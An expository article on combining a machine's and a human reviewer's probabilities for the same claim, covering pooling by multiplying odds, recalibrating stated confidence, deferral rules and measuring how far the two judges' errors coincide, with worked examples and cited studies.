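# Combining machine confidence with fallible human judgment in deferral decisions

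## When a machine and a human judge the same case

Combining machine confidence with human judgment means turning two probabilities for the same question, one from a statistical model and one from a person, into a single probability or decision. The machine may be a classifier that scores scans or a language model that checks facts. The person is usually an expert or a paid rater. People misstate how sure they are, and they may be wrong on the same cases as the machine. The term *judge* refers to either the person or the machine.

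In the standard example, from medicine, a diagnostic model can draw on millions of publications and patient records but lacks what a doctor learns from treating one patient for years. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) opens with this contrast. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had two uses in mind: models that triage chest X-rays for radiologists, and content moderation on platforms such as Facebook, where an algorithm filters the posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. They add that the expert may have information the model never receives, for instance because of privacy concerns.

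A newer use is rating AI output itself. Developers train language models partly on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer), and they also rely on people to evaluate models for harmful behaviour and monitor them in use. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, worry that the outputs people must check get longer and more complex with every model generation, and that the mistakes of raters under time pressure end up trained into the system. AI raters are easier to scale, but Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, point out that they may share blind spots with the systems they monitor and that deceptive inputs can fool them. Because both kinds of rater have weaknesses, there is interest in using them together.

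### One claim, two probabilities

Suppose an AI system answers a question about a bridge, and one sentence of the answer gives 1932 as the year it opened. Is that claim false? Half of all claims of this kind are, so the base rate is 50%. A human reviewer searches for a while and puts the probability that the claim is false at 80%. A fact-checking model, run separately on the same claim, gives 70%. (Both figures refer to "false". A judge who gave 30% would be answering "true" with a confidence of 70%.)

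In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built nearly this setting at Google DeepMind. Paid human raters and an AI rater with a search engine each judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. The team used sentences rather than whole answers because good reference labels are easier to collect for them. Almost everything one would want to know about the two judges depends on comparing their judgments with the truth, so someone has to establish such labels for at least a sample of claims.

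### Advice, pooling and deferral

There are three basic ways to arrange the work, and Nalisnick and colleagues derive most existing systems from them.

The machine can advise the human. The reviewer sees the model's 70%, perhaps with its supporting reasons, and then gives the final number, as a radiologist does when consulting computer vision while reading an image. This saves no human judgments, since the reviewer still handles every claim and must also read the advice. In principle it discards no information, but the 70% affects the final number only as much as the reviewer happens to weigh it. The reviewer's independent opinion is lost unless they write down a number before seeing the model's, because nobody can tell afterward whether they would have said 80% without it.

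*Pooling* uses a formula to combine the human's and the machine's independent judgments into one probability. Astronomers have found supernovae this way, by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. Pooling also takes the reviewer's time on every claim, and it discards the reasons behind each judgment. If the reviewer's 80% rests on a newspaper archive and the model's 70% on an encyclopedia page copied from that archive, the formula receives only the two numbers, with no sign that they share a source. One method that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse also discards the human's confidence, so a hesitant "false" counts the same as a certain one.

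In *deferral*, either the machine or the human decides each case alone. Usually the machine decides unless a *deferral rule*, which machine-learning papers call a rejector, passes the case to the human. Mozannar and Sontag write the system's total loss as the model's losses on the cases it keeps plus the expert's losses on the cases passed on, to which one can add a penalty for consulting the expert. Deferral saves labour because the human judges only the cases passed on. The raters in a study by Jain and colleagues rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, a thousand claims would take about 40 hours of human work, or eight hours if the rule passed on one claim in five.

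To make this saving, the rule gives up one of the two opinions. Either the model's 70% stands and the reviewer never opens the claim, or the reviewer's 80% stands and the 70% goes unused. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that in the standard version, the model hands over the case without any of its information. The rule also has to choose before the reviewer has reached the 80%, so it can use only the claim, the model's output and the reviewer's record on similar claims.

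Deferral and advice are easy to confuse, since both involve a human looking at a case that a machine has already looked at. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes them by what the designer allocates, which is authority in deferral and information in advice. A designer can also do both by showing the model's evidence to a reviewer who receives only the deferred cases. Work on AI oversight often uses "hybridization" for both pooling and deferral.

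Whatever the arrangement, the usual aim is *complementarity*, meaning that the combination is more accurate than either the human or the machine alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write a separate inequality for each comparison, which is useful because people often check only one. If the reviewer is right on 75 claims in 100 and the model on 82, the team must get more than 82 right. A team that gets 80 right improves on the reviewer, but the developer would do better to use the model alone.

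### Calibration and discrimination

A judge has good *calibration* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated judge gives each of fifty claims a 70% chance of being false, about 35 of them should turn out false. When the figures don't match, one can apply *recalibration*, which maps each stated confidence to how often judgments made with that confidence have been right.

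A judge can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If the base rate is 50%, a judge who answers "50%" to every claim is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling true claims from false ones. The formal definition in Nalisnick and colleagues accounts for this by making calibration relative to a way of grouping cases: the stated probability has to equal the average frequency within each group. If all cases form a single group, a judge who always states the base rate is calibrated. If each group contains only identical cases, a calibrated judge must state the exact probability for every case. Real judges fall somewhere in between, and two judges can both be calibrated while one knows far more than the other.

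The judge with the constant 50% lacks *discrimination*, which is how well a judge's confidence separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence. Suppose a judge gives three right answers, at confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones, at 70% and 55%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

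Shi and colleagues rightly measure the two properties separately. Rescaling all of a judge's confidences can make them match the observed frequencies without changing their order, and a deferral rule that selects the most doubtful cases depends on that order.

### Where the 90% comes from

For two probabilities that rest on separate evidence there is an old and simple rule, which is to multiply the odds. The odds corresponding to a probability p are p/(1−p), so the reviewer's 80% becomes 4 and the model's 70% becomes 2.33. Their product is 9.33, and odds of 9.33 are a probability of 9.33/10.33, or about 90%. In terms of the probabilities p and q themselves, the rule reads

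pq / (pq + (1−p)(1−q)),

which here is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06). Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on testimony, and defend it as a heuristic for anyone who learns another person's probability without hearing the evidence behind it.

Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and many people prefer to add. On this scale 50% is 0, the reviewer's 80% is 1.386 and the model's 70% is 0.847; the sum, 2.23, converts back to 90%. Alan Turing used this method on wartime ciphers. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979), who had been Turing's main statistical assistant, recounts that Turing spoke of the "factor" by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and that the codebreakers entered its logarithm on printed sheets. Good's *Weight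 of Evidence* states the principle that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence give final log-odds.

Multiplying the odds combines the reviewer's 80% and the model's 70% into 90% because both judgments support the same answer. An average would give 75%, which treats the model's 70% as a reason to doubt the reviewer. Easwaran and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure of the same dose. The first doctor should surely become more confident, and multiplying the odds gives over 99.8%. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, describe the rule as adding the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

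Combining the two judgments does not change the verdict on the bridge, since both judges already leaned towards "false". But if a developer's policy is to strike a claim only when the probability of falsehood exceeds 85%, the combined estimate is high enough to strike this one, while neither judge's estimate is high enough alone.

A base rate of 50% keeps the calculation simple because its odds are 1, which doesn't affect the result. With any other base rate, if both judges have already allowed for it, multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing by the base-rate odds once corrects this. If only 20% of claims were false (odds of 0.25), the same 80% and 70% would give odds of 4 × 2.33 / 0.25, or 37.3, which is about 97%. Judges who start from 20% and still arrive at 80% and 70% must have seen stronger evidence.

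### What the figure assumes

The 90% figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that when the reviewer reports 80% confidence, they are right 80% of the time. The model's 70% must be equally reliable, but a developer can check that by running the model on thousands of labelled claims. A reviewer's confidence is harder to check because their track record is short, and Nalisnick and colleagues think people are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence.

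The other assumption is that the two judges' errors are unrelated, which is called *independence given the truth*. Among false claims, knowing the reviewer's number doesn't help you predict the model's, and the same holds among true claims. This differs from plain independence, which no two competent judges have, because both respond to the truth and so tend to agree.

Counting makes it concrete. Take 2,000 claims, 1,000 false and 1,000 true. Suppose the reviewer gives 80% to 400 of the false claims and 100 of the true ones, and the model gives 70% to 350 of the false and 150 of the true. Both are calibrated at those values. If they are independent given the truth, the two numbers coincide on 40% of 35% of the false claims, which is 140, and on 10% of 15% of the true claims, which is 15. So 140 of 155 such claims are false, and that is the 90%. (Plain independence would have put the overlap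 at 125, not 155.)

The judges may also share some errors. If a popular website has the wrong dates for several bridges, for example, correct claims look false to anyone who consults it. The two numbers might then occur together on 60 true claims, instead of the 15 that independence would give. If nothing else changes, each judge is as calibrated as before, but only 140 of the 200 claims that receive both numbers are false. The correct probability that such a claim is false is therefore 70%, lower than the reviewer's own figure. Campagner and colleagues associate independence given the truth with a setting in which neither judge has access to the other's output. That is a sensible precaution, but it would not have helped here, because the website misled each judge separately. The problem can also arise without a false source. In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, a physician doesn't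 notice that a model's recommendation already takes key test results into account, and so counts them twice.

The damage can be measured with the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many cases, and lower is better. In the bridge case, the outcome is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true". If the claim is false, the reviewer's 80% scores 0.04, the model's 70% scores 0.09 and the pooled 90% scores 0.01. If it is true, they score 0.64, 0.49 and 0.81. Going from 80% to 90% therefore improves the score by 0.03 if the claim is false and worsens it by 0.17 if it is true. Over many claims of which 90% are false, the pooled 90% averages 0.09, against 0.10 for staying at 80%. With the misleading website, only 70% are false. Staying at 80% then averages 0.22, and the pooled 90%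 averages 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

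## Correcting each judge's stated confidence

The pooled 90% was calculated using the reviewer's stated 80% without correcting it. Suppose the developer checks the reviewer's record and finds that the reviewer was right only 70% of the time when they said 90%. Their 80% is probably too high as well, and the developer needs to estimate by how much.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, note some successes in training reviewers but describe it as difficult and often impractical. They instead propose transforming the reviewer's stated confidence afterwards, which anyone who uses the judgments can do.

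### From a track record to a correction

Correcting a judge's stated confidence requires a set of their past judgments for which the truth is now known. The data for each judgment are the judge's confidence in the answer they chose (20% confidence in "false" counts as 80% confidence in "true") and whether that answer was right. The judge should have made these judgments under the same conditions as future ones, using the same scale on the same kind of claim, without seeing the model's confidence.

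The next step is to group the judgments by stated confidence and plot the share that were right in each group. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's lie below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of judgments in each group. It depends somewhat on the choice of groups. The Brier score doesn't use groups, but it also improves when a judge is right more often, so both are useful.

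Then fit a curve through the points. The simplest useful one is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(stated).

Machine-learning researchers call this *Platt scaling*. A slope b below 1 moves confident judgments towards 50%, a slope above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%, and the intercept a shifts all judgments towards one answer. With a = 0, a stated 50% stays at 50%.

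When the reviewer said 90%, they were right 70% of the time. The log-odds of those figures are 2.197 and 0.847, so the slope is 0.847/2.197, or 0.39. Their 80% on the bridge has log-odds of 1.386. Multiplying that by the slope gives 0.53, which converts back to about 63%. By the same correction, they should be right about 54% of the time when they say 60%, which the developer can check against the record.

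If 63% is correct, stating the raw 80% for many such claims would give an average Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The corrected figure would average 0.23.

Correcting a judge's confidence also changes how much weight that judge gets when judgments are combined. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) kept an image classifier's answers fixed and varied only its confidence. The human–machine combination made about as many errors as the classifier alone when the classifier was very overconfident, and its error rate approached the human's when the classifier was very underconfident. The combination made fewer errors with calibrated confidence than in either case.

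The last step is to test the curve on judgments that weren't used to fit it, since any curve looks good on the data it was fitted to. This matters most when the record is short. If the 70% comes from 35 right answers out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%, and the corrected figure for a stated 80% could be from 55% to 73%. With 350 right answers out of 500, the corrected figure's range narrows to 60% to 66%.

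### Which curve to fit

*Temperature scaling* is the one-parameter version that people usually apply to neural networks. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before the conversion. With two possible answers, this is the log-odds line with a = 0 and b = 1/T, so the reviewer's slope of 0.39 corresponds to a temperature of about 2.6.

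*Isotonic regression* replaces the straight line with a weaker requirement, that higher stated confidence never map to a lower corrected one. Suppose the reviewer was right on 58% of the claims they gave 60%, 66% of those they gave 70%, 62% of those they gave 80% and 70% of those they gave 90%. The dip at 80% violates the requirement, so the method merges the two middle groups and assigns both their joint rate, which is 64% if they are equally large. The resulting step function can fit curves that a straight line can't, but it can also fit noise. If a judge said 99% four times and was right each time, the top step may sit at exactly 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, and then no evidence from the other judge could change the pooled answer. Anyone who plans to multiply odds should therefore cap the corrected values short of 0% and 100%.

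Xu and colleagues tried both methods on the confidence of GPT-5-mini and of lay raters. They fitted the curves on 634 questions and tested them on 952 others. The human figures are for the majority answer among up to three raters.

| Judge | Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, self-reported | none | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| | isotonic | 0.077 | 0.174 |
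| Human majority | none | 0.158 | 0.253 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.052 | 0.223 |
| | isotonic | 0.038 | 0.222 |

Using the judge's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored 0.214 for the model and 0.250 for the humans, so the raw confidences were almost useless as probabilities. Either correction made them useful, and which one was used made little difference.

With fewer labels, a simpler fit is safer. Kerrigan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to classifiers of small photographs. They initially assumed that such networks are overconfident, with a typical temperature of about 1.6, and used the labelled data to revise that assumption. Ten labelled images reduced one network's ECE from 5.2% to 3.0%, and 5,000 images did not lower it further. A more complex model, a regression with a separate weight for each combination of human and machine answers, sometimes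 made slightly fewer errors but needed far more labels. I expect a human's curve to need more than ten judgments, because people use a confidence scale less consistently than a network does.

Applying a slope alone treats 50% as the uninformative forecast, which is right for the bridge claim but not in general. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days, so the least informative forecast is 20%. If a forecaster there is as overconfident as the reviewer and says 30%, applying the slope of 0.39 alone gives 42%, which is further from the base rate. Applying it to the distance from the base rate gives 24%, which is closer. Platt scaling can learn this correction through the intercept if one fits it to the probability of rain (or of "false") rather than to confidence in the chosen answer. Peker and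 Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, correct averaged forecasts in a similar way. When the starting point is unknown, they estimate it by asking each forecaster to guess the others' average.

### Reviewers with short records

A developer may have thousands of judgments in total but only a few from each reviewer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants answered 18 questions on average, so a separate curve for each person would fit mostly noise. The team fitted one curve for all participants, which is stable but applies the same correction to cautious and reckless raters.

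A *hierarchical model* is the usual compromise. It gives each reviewer their own curve but pulls it towards the group's, more strongly when the reviewer's record is short. Suppose reviewers as a group are right 70% of the time when they say 90%, and a newcomer has been right 18 times out of 20 at that confidence. If the group's record counts as much as 40 of the newcomer's own judgments, the estimate is (28 + 18)/(40 + 20), or about 77%. The newcomer's stated 80% then becomes 68%, compared with 63% on the group's curve and 80% on a curve fitted to their own record alone. The model estimates the weight of 40 from how much reviewers differ, and gives the group more weight when they are much alike.

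The gain may be small. Han and Budescu report that modelling individual differences in this way improved accuracy only slightly in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

The same smoothing works for coarse ratings. If a form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", there is no numerical scale to adjust, so one counts how often the reviewer was right at each level and adds in the group's counts. Two people may mean different things by the same word, which is a reason to keep some individual adjustment. Where reviewers answer without stating their confidence, Kerrigan and colleagues use a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true answer. For true-or-false claims, the table reduces to two rates, the share of false claims the reviewer catches and the share of true claims they wrongly flag.

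### How people misstate their confidence

The studies that Han and Budescu review mostly find overconfidence, although averages of many people's forecasts tend to be underconfident. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found in 1981 that physicians gave probabilities of pneumonia as high as 88% when the actual figure was about 14%. But professional weather forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated when Murphy and Winkler examined them in 1984. The likely reason is that weather forecasters make many forecasts and soon learn the outcomes, while physicians often don't. A claim reviewer who never hears which verdicts were wrong lacks the same feedback.

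People also tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. For example, a reviewer might average 80% confidence on every topic but be right on 90% of claims about geography and 60% of claims about medicine. This reviewer is underconfident about geography and overconfident about medicine, so a single curve fitted to both topics would be wrong for each.

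Even two experts answering the same question can need opposite corrections. Han and Budescu give the example of two professional forecasters whom the European Central Bank asked in early 2001 about that year's inflation. The best slope for one was 0.62, which softens the forecast, and for the other 3.91, which sharpens it greatly. They chose each slope from a single forecast after the outcome was known, so the example can't show how much a correction made in advance would have helped. Still, it makes a standard discount for "human overconfidence" hard to defend.

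Some of the apparent miscalibration comes from the response scale. Xu and colleagues gave raters a slider from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("completely certain"), but a completely unsure rater still answers a yes-or-no question correctly about half the time. Correcting confidence on such a scale partly means converting it into probabilities, and not all of the raters' 0.158 calibration error reflects poor self-knowledge.

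### Reading a confidence off a language model

Several different numbers can be used as a language model's confidence in an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that they are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. Each number therefore needs its own calibration curve.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next word or word fragment as it generates text. Researchers can ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". They can also ask for a confidence score and average over the digits the model might write. For example, if the model has a 60% chance of writing a score in the eighties and a 40% chance of writing one in the sixties, taking the middle of each range gives an average of 77%.

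These numbers can be far off. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, on multiple-choice science questions. Confidence from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.38. Summing the log-probabilities instead raised it to 0.58. Asking the model to verify its own answer and using the probability of "True" as the confidence gave 0.32 to 0.34, depending on the prompt.

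*Agreement among repeated samples* can be measured without access to the model's internals, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer comes up. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On difficult four-option science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often and was then wrong 36% of the time. These models date from April 2025, so the percentages won't carry over to current ones, but current models could also repeat a misconception as consistently as a fact.

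The third option is to ask each judge how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 200 four-option questions and state a probability of being right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so it would have done better by stating 50% every time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, though one volunteer is little evidence about people in general.

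Strong models were underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Their stated confidence was 25%, but they were correct more often than that. Overconfidence is still the more common finding, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

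The best signal seems to depend on the task. On 50 questions, Ding found agreement slightly more informative than self-report or the probability of "True", but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Xu and colleagues found self-reported confidence more informative when they tested GPT-5-mini on 191 questions. Averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against roughly 0.7 for measures based on agreement alone. A developer with labelled claims can try each signal and keep the one that does best on held-out cases.

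### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration can leave a reviewer calibrated but useless for deferral, with the same confidence on every claim. Take two reviewers who are both right on 65% of claims. The first always states 90% confidence. The second states 90% on half the claims, where they are right 80% of the time, and 60% on the other half, where they are right 50% of the time. After correction, the first reviewer's confidence is always 65%, while the second's is 80% or 50%. Both are now perfectly calibrated, but only the second reviewer's confidence helps a deferral rule choose between claims, since the rule can send the 50% claims elsewhere and keep the rest.

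Correcting the first reviewer's numbers could not have produced this split, because a rising curve keeps the judgments in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. (Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties; in one test by Xu and colleagues, it rose from 0.804 to 0.809.) This is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of language models' confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. When confidence carries no signal, as Xu and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini on deception tasks, the best correction sets every judgment to the average.

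When recalibrating a judge's stated confidence can't help, another signal sometimes can. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and whose stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. For a human reviewer, the equivalent signal might be the topic of the claim or whether the reviewer found a primary source.

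Adding another judge also adds new information. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared the recalibrated forecasts of single language models with the combined forecasts of pairs. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 comparisons, even though choosing it by its score on the test questions should have favoured it.

### How corrections go wrong

Errors in the reference labels affect every correction. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A reviewer who is actually right 75% of the time at a stated 90% will appear to be right 70% of the time, because the label errors turn more right answers into apparent mistakes than the reverse. The true slope would be 0.5, and the bridge judgment should have become 67%, not 63%. Errors that the reviewer shares with the labels, by contrast, make the correction too weak. If whoever made the labels consulted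 the same misleading website as the reviewer, the reviewer's mistakes count as right answers. Kerrigan and colleagues also offer a method that needs no true labels and infers them from the human's and the model's answers. It assumes that the two err independently given the truth, so shared mistakes could bias it in the same way.

A curve that fits the old cases can also be wrong for new ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured confidence from repeated samples on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. The ECE was 17.6% on familiar questions and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. Extra training in calibration lowered these to 9.7% and 18.2%, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still almost twice as large.

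A change in the base rate alone can make the correction badly wrong. If the share of false claims falls from 50% to 20% and the reviewer keeps giving the same numbers for the same evidence, the corrected odds of 1.71 must be multiplied by 0.25, which lowers the corrected probability from 63% to 30%.

Deferral deliberately gives the reviewer a non-random sample of claims. In Xu and colleagues' data, the human majority was right on 49.9% of all test questions but on only 35.2% of the 122 where the model was least confident. A curve fitted to the reviewer's performance on all claims may therefore overestimate their accuracy on the deferred ones. The developer should fit the curve on deferred claims, or at least check it on them.

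Finally, reviewers may change how they use the scale. If a reviewer learns that their 90% has in practice meant 70%, they may start saying 70%, which the old slope will reduce to 58%. A reviewer who resents the discount may instead say 99%, which the old slope will reduce to 85%. Models also change when a provider updates them. Ding could not recover which exact versions had produced the course data and had to rerun part of the comparison with a version that was recorded. The practical safeguard is to keep checking the truth of a small random sample of current claims, recording the date and model version for each, and to refit the curve when recent points drift away from it.

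## Measuring how far human and machine err together

The corrected figures for the bridge claim are 63% from the reviewer and 70% from the model. Multiplying their odds gives 80%, which is valid only if the two judges err independently given the truth. We can't tell whether they do from either judge's record alone.

Suppose, as before, that the reviewer is right on 75 claims in 100 and the model on 82. The model's 18 mistakes could all fall among the reviewer's 25, in which case choosing between their answers could get at most 82 claims right. But if they never erred on the same claim, someone who always chose the correct answer would get all 100 right. Their individual accuracy would be the same either way, so to learn how much their mistakes overlap, the developer needs *jointly labelled* cases, meaning claims that both have rated separately and whose truth is known.

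### Why calibration does not protect a combination

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that good calibration does not remove the need for joint data. The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges and returns a yes-or-no answer. The rule is *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is right at least as often as the least accurate judge. It is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the answer of one particular judge, except perhaps when another judge states exactly 0% or 100%. If the chosen judge says exactly 50%, the rule must break the tie the same way every time. The theorem states, "Every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative."

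So a rule that sometimes sides with the reviewer and sometimes with the model will be less accurate than both in some settings. The proof constructs such a setting, and the table shows a small version of it. The percentages are each judge's probability that the claim is false.

| Number of claims | Truth | Reviewer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | true | 40% | 70% |
| 20 | false | 40% | 100% |
| 70 | false | 100% | 70% |

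The reviewer and the model are both calibrated on 120 claims. The reviewer gives 50 claims a 40% chance of being false, and 20 of them are. The model gives 100 claims a 70% chance of being false, and 70 of them are. Each judge gives its remaining claims a 100% chance, and all of those are false. The reviewer is therefore right on 100 of the 120 claims and the model on 90. Averaging the probabilities, multiplying the odds and following the more confident judge all give the answer "false" every time, which is right on 90. If another 120 claims are added with the judges' roles reversed, each judge is right on 190 of the 240, and all three rules are right on 180.

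A developer with jointly labelled claims would quickly notice that the claim is true whenever one judge gives 40% and the other 70%, and could use that fact to get all 240 right. The model's 70% is correct on average, but among the claims where the reviewer gives 40%, the correct figure is 0%.

The theorem describes the worst case but not how often real judges come near it. It also concerns yes-or-no accuracy. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, the basis of the Brier score, averaging never does worse than the worse judge. The exception for certainty suggests one safe arrangement, in which one judge decides and the other overrides only obvious errors, though even 95% confidence isn't enough for the guarantee. Any other combination requires either independence or data on how the judges behave together. Nobody can simply assume that a person and a model are independent, so combining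 them needs such data.

### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose both judges rate the same 400 claims, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 264 | 36 |
| Reviewer wrong | 64 | 36 |

They are both right or both wrong on 300 claims, or 75%. Some of that is chance, because two fairly accurate judges are bound to be right together often. With accuracies of 75% and 82%, independent judges would match on 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18, or 66%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the excess with Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

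κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

which here is 0.09/0.34, or 0.26. They call it *error consistency*. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the judges are always right and wrong together. Some studies report the ordinary correlation between the two right-or-wrong records instead, written φ, which is 0.27 here.

For a developer, the most important cell may be the 36 claims that the reviewer got right and the model got wrong, because these are the only model errors the reviewer could have corrected. If the two had the same accuracies but erred independently, there would have been 54 such claims. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore get 364 claims right, compared with 382 under independence.

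*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. Kappa is harder to interpret when their accuracies differ. Even if the reviewer made every one of the model's 72 mistakes, kappa would be only 0.79. If one judge never errs, kappa is zero whatever the other does. A low kappa between a person and a much better model may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy more than any difference in which cases are hard for each.

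Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure its uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, which here means drawing 400 claims at random from the 400, allowing repeats and keeping each claim's two judgments together, then recomputing kappa, and doing this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In their simulations it was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. For the table above it runs from about 0.16 to 0.37, and with 100 claims in the same proportions it would run from 0.05 to 0.48. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 1,900 claims. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed well-known comparisons of vision models with people, the general gap between humans and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

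### Correlation once the truth is fixed

Kappa does not distinguish hesitant mistakes from confident ones. Pooling adds the judges' log-odds, so the weights in a pooling formula depend on how those log-odds vary together among claims with the same true answer.

The developer should compute the correlation between the two judges' log-odds separately for false claims and true ones, because a single correlation over all claims also reflects both judges' ability to tell them apart. Suppose each judge's log-odds average +1 on false claims and −1 on true ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average and no shared error. If half the claims are false, the correlation over all claims is still 0.5. Platt scaling doesn't change either of the separate correlations, because it is linear in log-odds, but isotonic regression can. The developer should also cap extreme probabilities before computing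 the correlations, or a few near-certain judgments will dominate the result.

The two figures can differ a lot. In the earlier example of the website with wrong dates, the reviewer's 80% and the model's 70% occurred together on 60 true claims, compared with the 15 expected if they were independent. Coding each number as present or absent gives a correlation of 0.42 among the true claims and zero among the false ones. An average of 0.21 would hide that the judges share only false alarms.

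Splitting the sample also makes each estimate less precise. If 400 claims divide into 200 false and 200 true, a correlation of 0.4 within either group has a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.51.

### How much of the evidence is the same

A correlation shows that two judges' estimates move together, but not how much the second judge adds. Amin and colleagues address this with a model in which both judges average pieces of evidence (*cues*) from a common pool. Each cue equals the true value plus independent noise. The *overlap coefficient* λ is the share of the machine's cues that the human already has.

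Let H be the human's average and A the machine's. Then

A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã,

where Ã is the new part of the machine's signal, whose error is unrelated to the human's. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. If the human's and the machine's signals have precisions τ_H and τ_A, the new part has precision

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H).

Suppose a doctor and a model each average ten cues, five of which they share, so λ is 0.5. If each cue has a precision of 1, each average has a precision of 10. The new part of the model's average has a precision of 0.25/(0.1 − 0.025), or 3.3, so the two opinions together are worth 13.3 cues. A doctor who assumed the opinions were independent would count 20. The total is less than even the 15 distinct cues because the doctor sees only the model's average and can't fully separate the new cues from the shared ones.

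Amin and colleagues estimate λ as the slope from regressing the machine's estimate on the human's, with the truth held fixed. This works for estimates of a quantity, such as a price. For true-or-false questions, the slope should come from the reverse regression, of the human's log-odds on the machine's, because log-odds grow with the amount of evidence. In the same cue model, the correlation between the log-odds is the number of cues the human and machine share, divided by the geometric mean of their total numbers of cues. For the doctor and the model above, it is 5/10, or 0.5.

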